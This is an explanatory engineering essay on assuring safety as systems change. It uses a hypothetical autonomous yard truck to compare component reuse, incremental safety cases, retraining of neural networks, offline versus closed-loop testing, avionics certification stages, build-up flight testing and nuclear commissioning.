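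*Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues) describes three ways to reuse a component under ISO 26262. A company can develop the component for reuse under the standard, qualify an existing one that was not developed that way, or argue that long service has proven it.

The first kind is a "safety element out of context". Its developers don't know which vehicle it will go into, so they assume a context and develop the component for it. The engineers who later install it must check that their vehicle satisfies those assumptions. Šljivo and colleagues use a component that automatically positions the lifting arm of a construction machine, and they install it in two machines. They write "strong" contracts for behaviour that must hold in every machine and "weak" ones for behaviour that depends on the machine, such as the accuracy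 of a calculation.

The yard truck's new sensor could be such a component. Its maker might guarantee a range of 25 metres as long as the customer mounts it at a certain height and keeps the lens clean. The maker's test reports are valuable, but they don't show that the yard keeps the lens clean.

A "proven in use" claim relies on a component's service record. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) gives the incident rates that the record must stay below, from one per million hours for the least demanding safety level, A, to one per billion hours for the most demanding, D. By the 3/*r* rule, where *r* is the incident rate, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 million hours without an incident for level A and 3 billion for level D. A million cars that each run for an hour a day would take three days to reach the first figure and just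 over eight years to reach the second.

The record also has to be about the same component. The statistics in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) require similar components in similar surroundings, and a record of every failure and all time in use. After a bug fix, a component usually counts as a different one. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes the condition as an identical program on an identical chip, which rules out quick improvement by retraining a model.

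Schäbe and Braband test the idea on Ariane 5. They credit its inertial unit with 116 hours of error-free service, one hour for each Ariane 4 launch between 1988 and 2003, although many of those launches came after the accident. The alignment software ran for only about 40 seconds of each flight, or less than 80 minutes in total. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because it couldn't appear on that rocket's trajectory.

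The evidence for the yard truck's brakes might carry over better. If road trucks have used the same brake model for years, its record covers speeds well above 8 metres per second. The engineers would still have to check whether those trucks braked as often as the yard truck does, and whether their drivers reported weak brakes or just pressed the pedal harder.

### Features that conflict

Two features can each work alone but conflict when used together. Suppose one feature stops the yard truck when a person comes within 3 metres, and another keeps fire exits clear by making the truck drive on if it has stopped in front of one. If someone walks out of the exit, the first feature commands the truck to stay and the second commands it to move, even though each has passed its own tests. Once the engineers notice the conflict, they can easily decide that the person takes priority.

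In *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems*, Vogelsang and Fuhrmann (2017) measured how many opportunities for such conflicts exist in the driving dynamics and driver assistance software of a future BMW. The software had 94 features built from 325 smaller functions. They counted a dependency whenever a function in one feature sent data to a function in another, and found 1,451 dependencies. Only 9 features had none, and one feature influenced 53 others.

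The study indicates how far a change can spread, but it doesn't measure how often features conflict, because most of these dependencies are presumably intentional and harmless. It also suggests that engineers would miss much of this spread, since four BMW experts had not known about 58% of the dependencies the researchers showed them. They found most of the unfamiliar ones plausible once they looked at the signals involved. One expert explained that nobody explicitly documents dependencies between features that are known to work together. This saves effort at first, but the missing documentation becomes a problem when one of the features changes.

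A map like this can still reduce the work. The 94 features have 8,742 possible dependencies between them, and the analysis narrowed these to about a sixth. But it left out dependencies between features that share a function without exchanging data, and between features that affect each other through the outside world. For example, if one feature heats the yard truck's brakes and another relies on them being cool, the analysis would miss the dependency because no signal passes between the two.

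### Safety cases built in increments

A safety case describes a system at one moment. To keep it useful as the system changes, engineers can write down what would make them doubt it. In eliminative argumentation, which is based on this idea, confidence in a claim grows as engineers resolve the listed doubts. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) distinguish doubts about a claim ("unless the valve is stuck"), about a piece of evidence (the team tested a different version) and about the reasoning that connects them.

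In the simplest example, the doubt is whether a sorting routine contains a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that it doesn't. A formal proof would raise this to high confidence, but nobody has produced one yet. The safety case therefore records the current confidence and how to increase it. Any doubt the engineers accept without resolving stays visible as residual doubt.

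This structure suits the yard truck because a change brings back specific doubts. Once the engineers fit the new sensor, the doubt "the team tested a different version" applies to every earlier test of obstacle stopping until someone explains why the result still holds. Reports from the yard can also strengthen a doubt the engineers had considered resolved.

The method depends on people thinking of the right doubts, and Diemert and colleagues concede that this needs an argument of its own. The confidence levels are also a matter of judgement. Resolving nine doubts out of ten doesn't give 90% confidence, since the tenth may be the one that matters. The method's main benefit may be its effect on the engineers' attitude. The inquiry into the Nimrod fire found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so its safety case became a paperwork exercise.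 The yard truck's long run of clean trips could encourage the same assumption.

Experience in service can also prompt changes to a safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes that developers of automated vehicles track safety indicators, look for the root cause when one crosses its threshold, and then either recalibrate the assumptions and thresholds or restructure the argument. Raising a threshold is easier than rebuilding an argument, so when developers raise one, a reviewer should ask for evidence that the old threshold was wrong.

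Abeywickrama and colleagues, whose tool rewrites parts of a safety argument for a nuclear inspection robot, also describe how to handle changes after the robot enters service. Engineers would collect the changes, monitor logs and incident reports, and sort the argument's claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They would also estimate the resources needed to produce new evidence for each claim. Software could repeat the analyses that need few resources, leaving people to review those that are critical or need more.

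Only the automatic rewriting and some checks on a model of the robot have been demonstrated so far. The checks confirmed, for example, that the robot's safety controller can't deadlock. People still add the labels for tracking later changes by hand, and the monitoring and sorting remain future work. The result shows that software can keep an argument up to date when the evidence comes from a calculation, but the yard truck's brake tests need a track, a loaded trailer and several days.

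### The cost of frequent releases

The engineers whom Borg and colleagues interviewed each spent an average of 50 to 100 hours a year on change impact analysis. Their estimates for a typical analysis ranged from five minutes to two days. These figures don't include repeating the tests, which can take much longer. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) write in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that building and maintaining safety cases by hand is slow and prone to inconsistencies, especially when a system changes quickly.

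Suppose the yard truck's developers make 12 changes a year and a full set of track tests takes ten days. Releasing all the changes together requires ten days of testing a year, while monthly releases require 120. If impact analysis cuts each monthly set to two days, the total falls to 24. The saving depends on the analysis being right. Unsure teams tend to repeat too much, and Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found these analyses are often overly pessimistic. Tools that follow links between a system and its safety case can help, but *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) notes that one of them still relies on people to remove false alarms.

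Frequent releases also leave each version with a short service record. A month of trips without a failure can rule out only failures more frequent than one in 2,000 trips. Evidence about rarer failures has to come from other tests or carry over from earlier versions. No version runs long enough to support a "proven in use" claim that requires a year of unchanged service.

Small releases have safety benefits, though. Fixes reach the truck sooner, and if something goes wrong there are fewer changes to investigate and undo. Engineers also analyse a change while they still remember it. One junior developer told Borg and colleagues how hard it was to update an analysis from half a year earlier. The company they studied compromises by analysing new development in bundles, then bug fixes one by one after the code is complete.

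For the yard truck, it makes sense to release the new sensor first and keep the speed at 5 metres per second. At that speed, the truck needs to detect obstacles 11.55 metres away, so the new sensor's guaranteed range of 25 metres leaves a wide margin. The engineers can compare its readings with the old sensor's in rain and at dusk while they test the brakes from 8 metres per second on the track. This takes two releases instead of one, but if the truck starts stopping for no reason after the first, the engineers will know that the higher speed isn't the cause.

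## Learned components and systems without separate layers

The yard truck's engineers could work out what a new sensor would change because people had written down what the old one guaranteed. Software that learns from examples makes this much harder. Suppose the engineers want obstacle stopping to use a neural network that finds people and forklifts in camera images. A training program shows the network labelled images and adjusts its weights, which may number in the millions or billions, until its answers mostly match the labels, without anyone writing rules for recognising a person.

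Classical assurance depends on a near-complete understanding of how critical components work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider such understanding infeasible for learned components, because developers arrive at the components' behaviour by experiment. Developers hope a network that handles its training examples will handle all similar ones, but no document defines "similar".

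Engineers can still write requirements for a network, such as detecting anyone within 12 metres in the worst light the yard allows, but checking them is difficult because a network can have gaps inside its operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. Its domain excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones, which may appear in too few training images. The network may also fail to learn a sign that was in the training data, because the developers chose the settings with the best overall score. A monitor that checks only whether the car is still in Europe would miss both gaps.

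Errors also depend on context, and an average can hide this. If 2% of the yard truck's test images show dusk and the network fails on half of them, those failures lower its overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

### Retraining

To fix the dusk problem, the engineers add more dusk images and retrain the network. A fix to ordinary software changes a few lines, and engineers can trace what depends on them. Retraining can change every weight, so the new network may give different answers for images that have nothing to do with dusk. Change impact analysis then does little to narrow down what needs retesting, because the whole network is affected.

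*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduces a measure of this damage called the negative flip rate, which is the share of all test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old network is right on 950 of 1,000 images and the new one on 970. The new network may have fixed 20 mistakes and made no new ones, or it may have fixed 50 and made 30 new ones. Those 30 are negative flips, a rate of 3%. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second the truck may no longer stop for some people it used to stop for.

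Even a small change to a model can cause flips. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) cites a finding that two models can disagree in this way in a significant number of cases even if they differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports the same problem in language software after very slight changes to training. In *MUSCLE* (2024), negative flip rates after updates to large language models reached more than 60%, and updates with smaller gains caused more flips. Rates for language tasks don't carry over to driving, especially where the researchers counted any small drop in a continuous score as a flip.

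*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) provides some similar evidence from driving. It describes a method that adjusts driving models while they run, to cope with noisy camera images. The method raised the driving scores of all five models on ten simulated routes. In a separate analysis of individual scenarios, planning errors mostly fell but rose in some scenarios.

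Developers can reduce flips by giving more weight in training to examples that the old model got right, or by combining several models. They also need to compare the two versions case by case. By the 3/*r* rule, if the new network passes 3,000 independent cases that the old one passed, they can rule out a flip rate above one in 1,000 on such cases. This works only if they keep those cases out of the training data, which they may be tempted not to do when the network needs to learn those cases.

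### When a better detector makes the truck worse

A new network that does better than the old one in every case can still make the truck more dangerous, because the layer above may have adapted to the old network's errors.

Suppose the old network reports every obstacle as 1.5 metres nearer than it is, and nobody has noticed. The engineers tuned the truck's braking on a test track at 5 metres per second and found that it stopped reliably if it braked when the reported distance fell to 6 metres. They then install a new network that measures distance perfectly.

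| | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reported distance | 1.5 m too short | None |
| Reported distance when braking starts | 6 m | 6 m |
| True distance when braking starts | 7.5 m | 6 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 7 m | 7 m |
| Result | Stops with 0.5 m to spare | Hits the obstacle at 2.2 m/s (8 km/h) |

The new network would outperform the old one in any comparison on recorded images. In this example, an engineer could find the figure of 6 metres in the code and correct it. If the planner were also a neural network and had learned to drive from the old network's outputs, its compensation would be spread across its weights, with no single figure to correct. The engineers would have to retrain the planner with the new network and test the two together.

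In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) found a mismatch between how accurately software predicts where other road users will go and how well a vehicle drives using those predictions. They paired each predictor with two planners in 50 simulated scenes. The simple planner used only the most likely prediction, while the contingency planner prepared for several possible futures. The table gives the average error of each predictor's best guess and a driving score from 0 to 1.

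| Predictor | Prediction error | Score with simple planner | Score with contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple rules of motion | 1.5 to 2.9 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

With the simple planner, the most accurate learned predictor did worse than rules that ignore the road. With the contingency planner, MTR-Mini did better than the full MTR model despite having 86% fewer parameters. It collided in one scene and MTR in four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the planner mattered more than the choice among the learned predictors. Even with perfect predictions, the simple planner collided in six scenes. Bouzidi and colleagues think unsteady predictions are part of the explanation, because the simple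 planner keeps changing its plan when a prediction jumps between two possibilities.

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) examines the effect of switching a car to a perception model that uses more compute. Using the larger model everywhere reduced one planner's safety loss, a measure of danger, by 9.8% overall, but the loss rose in 44% of the situations where it changed. A second planner's loss changed in only 5 of 1,440 situations. These changes were rare, and according to the paper, their sizes may differ in a car that acts on its own decisions. The pattern is still a reason not to accept a perception upgrade based only on its average effect.

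### Testing the model and testing the vehicle

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of test. In a model-level test, engineers run a network on stored data and compare its outputs with the correct answers. In a system-level test, the network controls a real or simulated vehicle, and engineers observe what the vehicle does. Model-level tests are much cheaper, so researchers have studied how well they predict system-level results.

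An early study, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), compared model-level measures with driving performance in a simulator. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), the study used 45 models, and even the best measures predicted driving performance only loosely.

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) compared model-level and system-level tests of three steering networks in 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed the model-level test, which used stored images, if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. It passed the system-level test, in which it steered a simulated car, if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two tests disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed the model-level test and failed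 the system-level test. In one scenario its error was below one degree on every image, but the errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres off centre.

Stored images come from a car driven by an expert. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that model-level tests therefore evaluate a network in situations an expert gets into, while system-level tests evaluate it in situations its own driving creates. For example, if the yard truck drifts towards a row of trailers, its cameras show a view that a careful driver would never have recorded.

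Other early work found closer agreement between model-level and system-level results. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 object detectors into the same simulated driving system and changed nothing else. The best model-level score had a correlation of 0.85 with the driving score and 0.91 with the number of collisions, where 1 is a perfect match. Computing that score took about four minutes, while a system-level test took three days. In 2023, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella also found that model-level and system-level failures agreed, both in simulation and on a small physical car, as long as the stored images resembled those just before a failure and had accurate labels.

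Newer studies have covered more models and harder driving. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of a driving model on 36 simulated routes. Two measures designed to predict driving performance had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. Their own measure reached 0.69 by giving more weight to errors where the network was unsure. They estimated this uncertainty by running the same image several times with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how much the outputs varied. A correlation of 0.69 accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in driving scores, so the measure can help developers choose which models to test further but can't replace driving tests. In trials with small real vehicles, the measure again did well, although a plain average of the errors predicted the driving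 score better on the longer outdoor routes.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for different driving systems. Among seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one did not reliably predict the driving score in a simulator. A newer model-level score called NAVSIM predicted it much better. NAVSIM checks a planned four-second path for progress, collisions and leaving the road, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. Its ranking of eight systems had a correlation of 0.90 with the simulator's.

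That figure is less reassuring about safety than it looks, because the simulator's driving score also rewards progress and penalises slow driving. A system called SafeDrive had the best results of the eight for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but came only fifth in the simulator, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. NAVSIM's collision measure alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with the driving score, partly because all eight systems scored close to the maximum on that measure. An engineer who needs evidence about collisions should count them directly rather than rely on the driving score. A combined score can also hide differences between systems. *WorkIng* (2026), a set of tests in highway work zones, gave two planners driving scores only 0.02 apart, although one completed more of each route and the other broke fewer rules.

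Waymo's researchers found that model-level tests worked well under narrower conditions. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), they trained models of one design at different sizes and let each drive in 30-second simulations. As they spent more computing power on training, errors on stored data and failures in simulation both fell smoothly. They counted a run as a failure if the car collided or made much more or less progress than a human driver had. Since the models were trained to imitate human drivers, some agreement between the two tests is unsurprising. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports similar trends in another simulator, though the gains for models that imitate human drivers levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

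The studies conflict less than they seem to. A model-level test is a reasonable guide when developers change one thing and keep the rest of the design fixed, as Waymo and Schreier and colleagues did, but it is a poor guide across different designs or when a new planner uses the model's outputs differently. The yard truck's engineers could use stored images to reject bad versions of the network overnight, but they need to test the complete truck on a track before accepting one.

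### The dispute over end-to-end driving

If testing learned layers separately reveals so little about the whole system, developers might as well train everything together in an end-to-end learned system. Supporters argue that hand-built interfaces discard information. For example, a perception layer might describe a worker beside a trailer to the planner as "person, not moving", leaving out that the camera image shows her leaning forward, about to step out. Joint training also uses planning mistakes to correct the perception that led to them.

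Waymo's scaling study offers some support. The models' error appeared to be approaching a lower limit, and the researchers suspected that this was partly because the models received a limited set of features from perception. They also named other possible causes, such as the limited amount of data, and left the question open.

The supporters' better evidence is how quickly end-to-end models have improved. In the results Wang and colleagues collected, UniAD, a well-known model from 2023, completed 16% of the simulated routes without breaking a rule. DiffRefiner, from 2025, completed 71%. According to Aich and colleagues, learned systems have also overtaken modular ones on a public leaderboard for the same simulator. But the best models still failed on more than a quarter of the routes, and neither comparison separates the effect of joint training from the effects of better data or larger networks.

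Critics object that joint training removes the places where engineers gather evidence. If a truck with separate layers drives towards a person, its engineers can check the list of detected objects to see whether perception missed the person or the planner failed to respond to her. They can also test one layer with perfect inputs. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true positions of all objects in view of the cameras. One planner succeeded in 89.7% of events and the other in only 56.8%. A better detector could therefore do little for the second planner, and its developers could find this out only because the system had a boundary where they could replace the detector's output. Bouzidi and colleagues likewise say that modular systems remain popular because they are easier to interpret, validate and develop.

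The experiments on detectors and predictors weaken but don't remove this objection. A boundary between two learned layers helps engineers find the cause of a failure, but good results for each layer don't guarantee a safe vehicle. Splitting the truck's software into perception and planning would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust learned components as little as possible and guard them with simpler ones. They concede that this is difficult for a driverless car, because a guard has to perceive other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning too. They suggest several lines of defence, in which simpler systems guard the learned guards, with conventional engineering at the bottom. Assurance then depends partly on how different the guards are from what they guard, because two networks trained on the same images may well miss the same person.

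### Waymo's mixed design

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes a design between these positions. Waymo trains its model end to end, so corrections can pass through all of it. Its parts exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning the model learned during training. But the model also produces outputs that people and ordinary software can read, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road.

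One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, built with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lanes beside it are clear, so a car relying only on a list of objects might drive past. The second part can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. A third part uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path. Because the full model is too large for a car, Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce its behaviour. A separate validation layer in the car checks each planned path.

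The readable outputs restore some of the layer boundaries that critics want. Engineers can compare the object list with what was really there, and the validation layer can reject a path that passes through a listed object. But the planner also uses the embeddings, so a correct object list doesn't prove that the planner chose the path for a good reason.

The value of the validation layer depends on how independent it is of the main model. Waymo calls the layer separate and rigorous, but also says that the main model produces signals for validating paths. If the checks rely on those signals, a pedestrian whom the model fails to detect could be missing from both the plan and the check. Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, over more than 100 million driverless miles. That result reflects its whole operation, including where and when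 the cars drive, so it can't show how much this design contributed.

### What engineers can still stage

Some layers remain separate whatever software runs above them. The yard truck's brakes slow it at the same rate whether the command comes from a short program or a large neural network, so engineers can test the brakes first and rely on the results as long as the truck stays within the tested conditions. They can also fit a speed limiter that the network cannot change.

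This matters even more for robot foundation models, large models that learn many tasks, often from several kinds of robot, and turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement. Nobody can list everything that such a robot may be asked to do. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, therefore let the model propose an action but leave the authority to carry it out with other parts of the robot, which check whether the action is allowed in the present conditions and enforce limits on speed, force and workspace. These protections have to keep working if the model fails. They can't always stop the robot, because it may be balancing or holding a heavy object.

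Engineers can transfer a model's knowledge to a new robot more easily than the evidence for its safety. The model may still recognise a glass, but the new robot's grip, reach and braking are different, so engineers have to test those again.

Yang and colleagues also propose six levels for grading how strong a claim the evidence supports.

| Level | What the evidence supports | When something goes wrong |
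|---|---|---|
| T0 | No claim, whatever the robot has done in demonstrations | No proven response |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within independent physical limits | A person supervises continuously and takes over |
| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring | The robot stops or enters a controlled state after known faults, with a person as backup |
| T3 | A complete task in specified conditions | The robot recovers or asks for help in time |
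| T4 | Several tasks in a tested domain | The robot handles foreseeable failures without immediate help |
| T5 | Continued operation as tasks, models and conditions change | People and software restrict or withdraw permissions when the evidence lapses |

A level applies to one robot doing a stated task in stated conditions, and can't be higher than the robot's weakest safety-critical part allows. A robot with a very capable model may therefore stay at T1, while a simple industrial machine reaches T4. The proposal sets no numerical thresholds and isn't a certification scheme, so two assessors could still place the same robot at different levels. Its main use is to stop developers from treating a more capable model as a reason for less supervision.

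The proposal also separates finishing a task from finishing it safely. Suppose the yard truck attempts 100 jobs and completes 95, but passes too close to a person during three of those 95. Its completion rate is 95% and its safe-success rate is 92%. The five unfinished jobs also need sorting by what happened, since stopping for a blocked route is less serious than hitting a trailer.

Engineers can then widen the conditions and the network's authority in steps. They might first run a learned route follower in the truck while a person drives, and record what it would have done. This is safe and uses real conditions, but it is still a model-level test, because the network's steering output does not affect the truck's path or the network's later inputs. They could next let it steer on a closed track, at low speed and with a driver ready to brake. After that, it could work on one route in the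 yard, in daylight, before the engineers allow other routes or remove the driver.

Retraining can return the truck to an earlier step. Yang and colleagues say that developers should not release an update just because it improves an average score, and that a robot can lose its level when its configuration changes. If the engineers retrain the route follower to handle snow, they might put a driver back in the cab until they have repeated the route follower's track tests, including those on dry ground. They can still use the existing test results for the brakes and the speed limiter.

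## Staged acceptance in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power

The yard truck's engineers can decide when a learned route follower is ready to leave the test track, but aircraft makers and nuclear operators usually need someone else's agreement before they move to the next stage. Their work stops at hold points until someone has reviewed and accepted specified evidence. Spaceflight has similar procedures, but Boeing's Starliner capsule still made its first flight with serious defects.

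### Aircraft, systems and software

Aviation divides the work between standards. ARP4754B, which the engineering society SAE International published in 2023, covers the aircraft and its systems. DO-178C, published in 2011 by the US standards body RTCA, covers software. Requirements pass down from one to the other, and evidence passes back up:

1. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as slowing down after landing, and assess what would happen if each one failed or acted at the wrong time.
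2. They give each function an assurance level, from A for failures that could destroy the aircraft to E for failures that don't affect safety.
3. They divide the function among systems, then among pieces of software and electronics, and validate the requirements at each level.
4. Programmers develop each piece of software under DO-178C, at the level it has inherited.
5. Engineers combine the pieces and verify the systems, then the whole aircraft.

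The level determines how much evidence the programmers need.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests have to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision changes the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision comes out both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements only |
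| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose the yard truck stops if its sensor detects an obstacle, someone presses the stop button, or the radio link fails. These three conditions have eight combinations. Level A coverage requires only four of them, the one in which no condition is true and the three in which exactly one is true.

Testing can't demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours, so these levels aren't measured failure rates. Aviation instead requires more thorough work where a failure would do more harm, and infers from that work that the result is reliable enough. Coverage is also limited evidence, since a faulty line can run in every test without producing a wrong value.

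The aviation authority typically reviews the software four times, looking at the plans, the development, the verification and the final result. Developers have to correct or justify whatever the reviewers find. But compliance with DO-178C mainly shows that the software meets its requirements. If the engineers working under ARP4754B approve a wrong requirement, software that implements it correctly can still comply at Level A.

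### Accepting a shared computer in stages

Aircraft functions used to run on separate hardware, but in integrated modular avionics, several functions run as separate applications on a shared computer. *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the European aviation safety agency (EASA), lists the risks: one failure can disable several functions, identical modules can share a design error, and applications that passed their own tests may not work together as intended.

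RTCA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) Development Guidance and Certification Considerations* (2005), known as DO-297, divides acceptance into four main tasks and adds two for later changes and reuse.

| Task | What enters | What developers have to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Module | A shared part, such as a computer or operating system | It provides its services, keeps applications apart and has documented limits |
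| 2. Application | A program, such as a brake controller | It stays within the module's limits |
| 3. System | The computer with all its applications | The whole set stays within the limits, and the settings are right |
| 4. Aircraft | The system, installed | It works with the rest of the aircraft |
| 5. Change | A modified module or application | They know what the change affects and have repeated the necessary work |
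| 6. Reuse | An accepted module or application in a new project | The earlier evidence applies to the new use |

The documented limits form the usage domain, which EASA defines as an exhaustive list of conditions that a module's users must respect. These conditions work like the assumptions in an interface contract.

A system can fail Task 3 even if every application in it passes Task 2. Suppose the yard truck's computer repeats its work every 100 milliseconds and lets any one application use up to 50. Brake control needs 20, obstacle stopping 40 and job planning 50. Each application passes Task 2, but together they need 110 milliseconds, so the system fails Task 3.

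In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to accept each stage. According to its *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), the FAA won't accept an application until it has accepted all the modules the application depends on, or a system until it has accepted all the applications. Known problems don't always stop the work, but EASA asks developers to assess how each open problem in a shared part could affect every aircraft function that uses the part. If developers rely on a workaround, they have to document it, show that it works and make sure users adopt it.

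The main benefit of this process is what DO-297 calls composability. In a composable system, adding an application doesn't invalidate anything engineers have already verified about the others. They can test the new application and its use of shared resources without retesting every old application. Composability depends on robust partitioning, which keeps applications isolated even when hardware fails or one of them misbehaves. The seL4 kernel provides similar isolation.

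Partitioning can't stop an application from sending a wrong value through a channel it is allowed to use. If the yard truck's perception software reports a person as a shadow, the obstacle-stopping software will receive that error no matter how well the computer separates the two programs.

The FAA can issue an acceptance letter for a module or application so that another project can reuse the evidence. Any change to that component, even a small fix, invalidates its letter and requires a new one, but the letters for unchanged components remain in force. The FAA doesn't issue these letters for complete systems or their installation in an aircraft, so a project can't simply reuse the acceptance of one combination for another.

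EASA gives formal credit through a separate equipment authorisation instead of the letters, and the aircraft's developers must still show that the equipment suits their design. Ariane 5's developers relied on a unit's earlier qualification in a new setting, and both approaches guard against this.

The numbered stages are also flexible. EASA lets developers move objectives from one task to another, and FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft replacement for the 2013 guidance, makes clear that the tasks need not follow a single sequence. EASA also accepts a platform developed from the bottom up, before the final aircraft functions are settled, as long as developers later check that the platform's limits satisfy the system's requirements.

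### Build-up flight testing

Once the aircraft is ready to fly, test pilots start in conditions where engineers expect a wide safety margin, then make each test point slightly more demanding than the last. For example, they may increase speed in steps to check for flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy a wing. At each speed, engineers shake the wing and measure how quickly the vibration dies away. If it lasts longer than predicted, the test team returns to a slower speed and investigates before going any faster.

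The yard truck's engineers could do the same when raising its speed from 5 to 8 metres per second. The stopping-distance formula predicts 9.6 metres at 6 metres per second. If the truck takes 10.5 metres, they should find out why before trying 6.5 metres per second, even if it stopped well short of the foam target, because the formula they were relying on for the next step has just given a wrong prediction.

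Build-up works best when small changes in conditions cause small changes in behaviour, but in software a small change can cause a sudden failure. Ariane 5's alignment software could convert a value of 32,767 but failed at 32,768. If engineers had increased the rocket's speed in small steps, its flight path would have given them no warning, but a record of the value inside the software would have shown it approaching the limit. Engineers who use build-up on software therefore need to log internal values as well as the machine's movements.

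DARPA and the US Air Force have applied this method to piloting software trained by machine learning. They first flew such software on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in December 2022, after trials in simulation. DARPA announced in April 2024 that they had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights by September 2023.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off, but DARPA reported they never had to do so during the dogfights.

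As a service record, 21 flights without a failure are very little evidence. By the 3/*r* rule, they rule out only failure rates above about one in seven flights, and even that assumes the same software flew every time. The team could still fly safely because the aircraft was well understood and trained people could take over, which is runtime assurance with a human fallback. The flights are good evidence that developers can change learned software quickly under that protection, but not that the protection is unnecessary.

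### Commissioning a nuclear power plant

A nuclear plant can't be tested in every condition until it is loaded with fuel, and mistakes are much harder to correct after that. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *SSG-28 Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants* therefore puts as much testing as possible before fuel loading. Tests progress from single components to the whole plant and from milder conditions to harsher ones.

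| Stage | What enters | What the team tests |
|---|---|---|
| Component and system tests | Pumps, valves, instruments and the systems they form | Whether each meets its design requirements |
| Overall tests without fuel | The combined systems | Whether they work together, and whether the structures are strong and leak-tight |
| Fuel loading and subcritical tests | Nuclear fuel | Whether the core and its instruments are ready, before any chain reaction can sustain itself |
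| First criticality and low power | A self-sustaining chain reaction | Whether the core behaves as predicted while it produces little heat |
| Power ascension | More heat, added in steps | How the whole plant responds at each power level |

Before loading fuel, the operator must have its full emergency arrangements in place and tested. Outside reviewers may also visit. According to *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), these visits typically take place after tests of the heated plant, one to two months before the first fuel is loaded.

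First criticality is the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself, and operators can predict when it will happen as they approach it. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. Below criticality, *k* is less than 1, and a steady neutron source in the core gives a count rate proportional to

1/(1 − *k*)

In this simplified example, operators gradually withdraw the control rods, which absorb neutrons. As *k* approaches 1, the count rises without limit, so its inverse falls towards zero. The operators plot the inverse after each step and extend the line.

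| Rods withdrawn | Neutrons counted per second | First count divided by present count |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 40% | 200 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 400 | 0.25 |

The line reaches zero at 80%, so the operators expect criticality there. A common rule is to go no more than half the remaining distance before measuring again, which here means stopping at 70%. The line may bend in a real reactor, so the operators update the prediction after every step.

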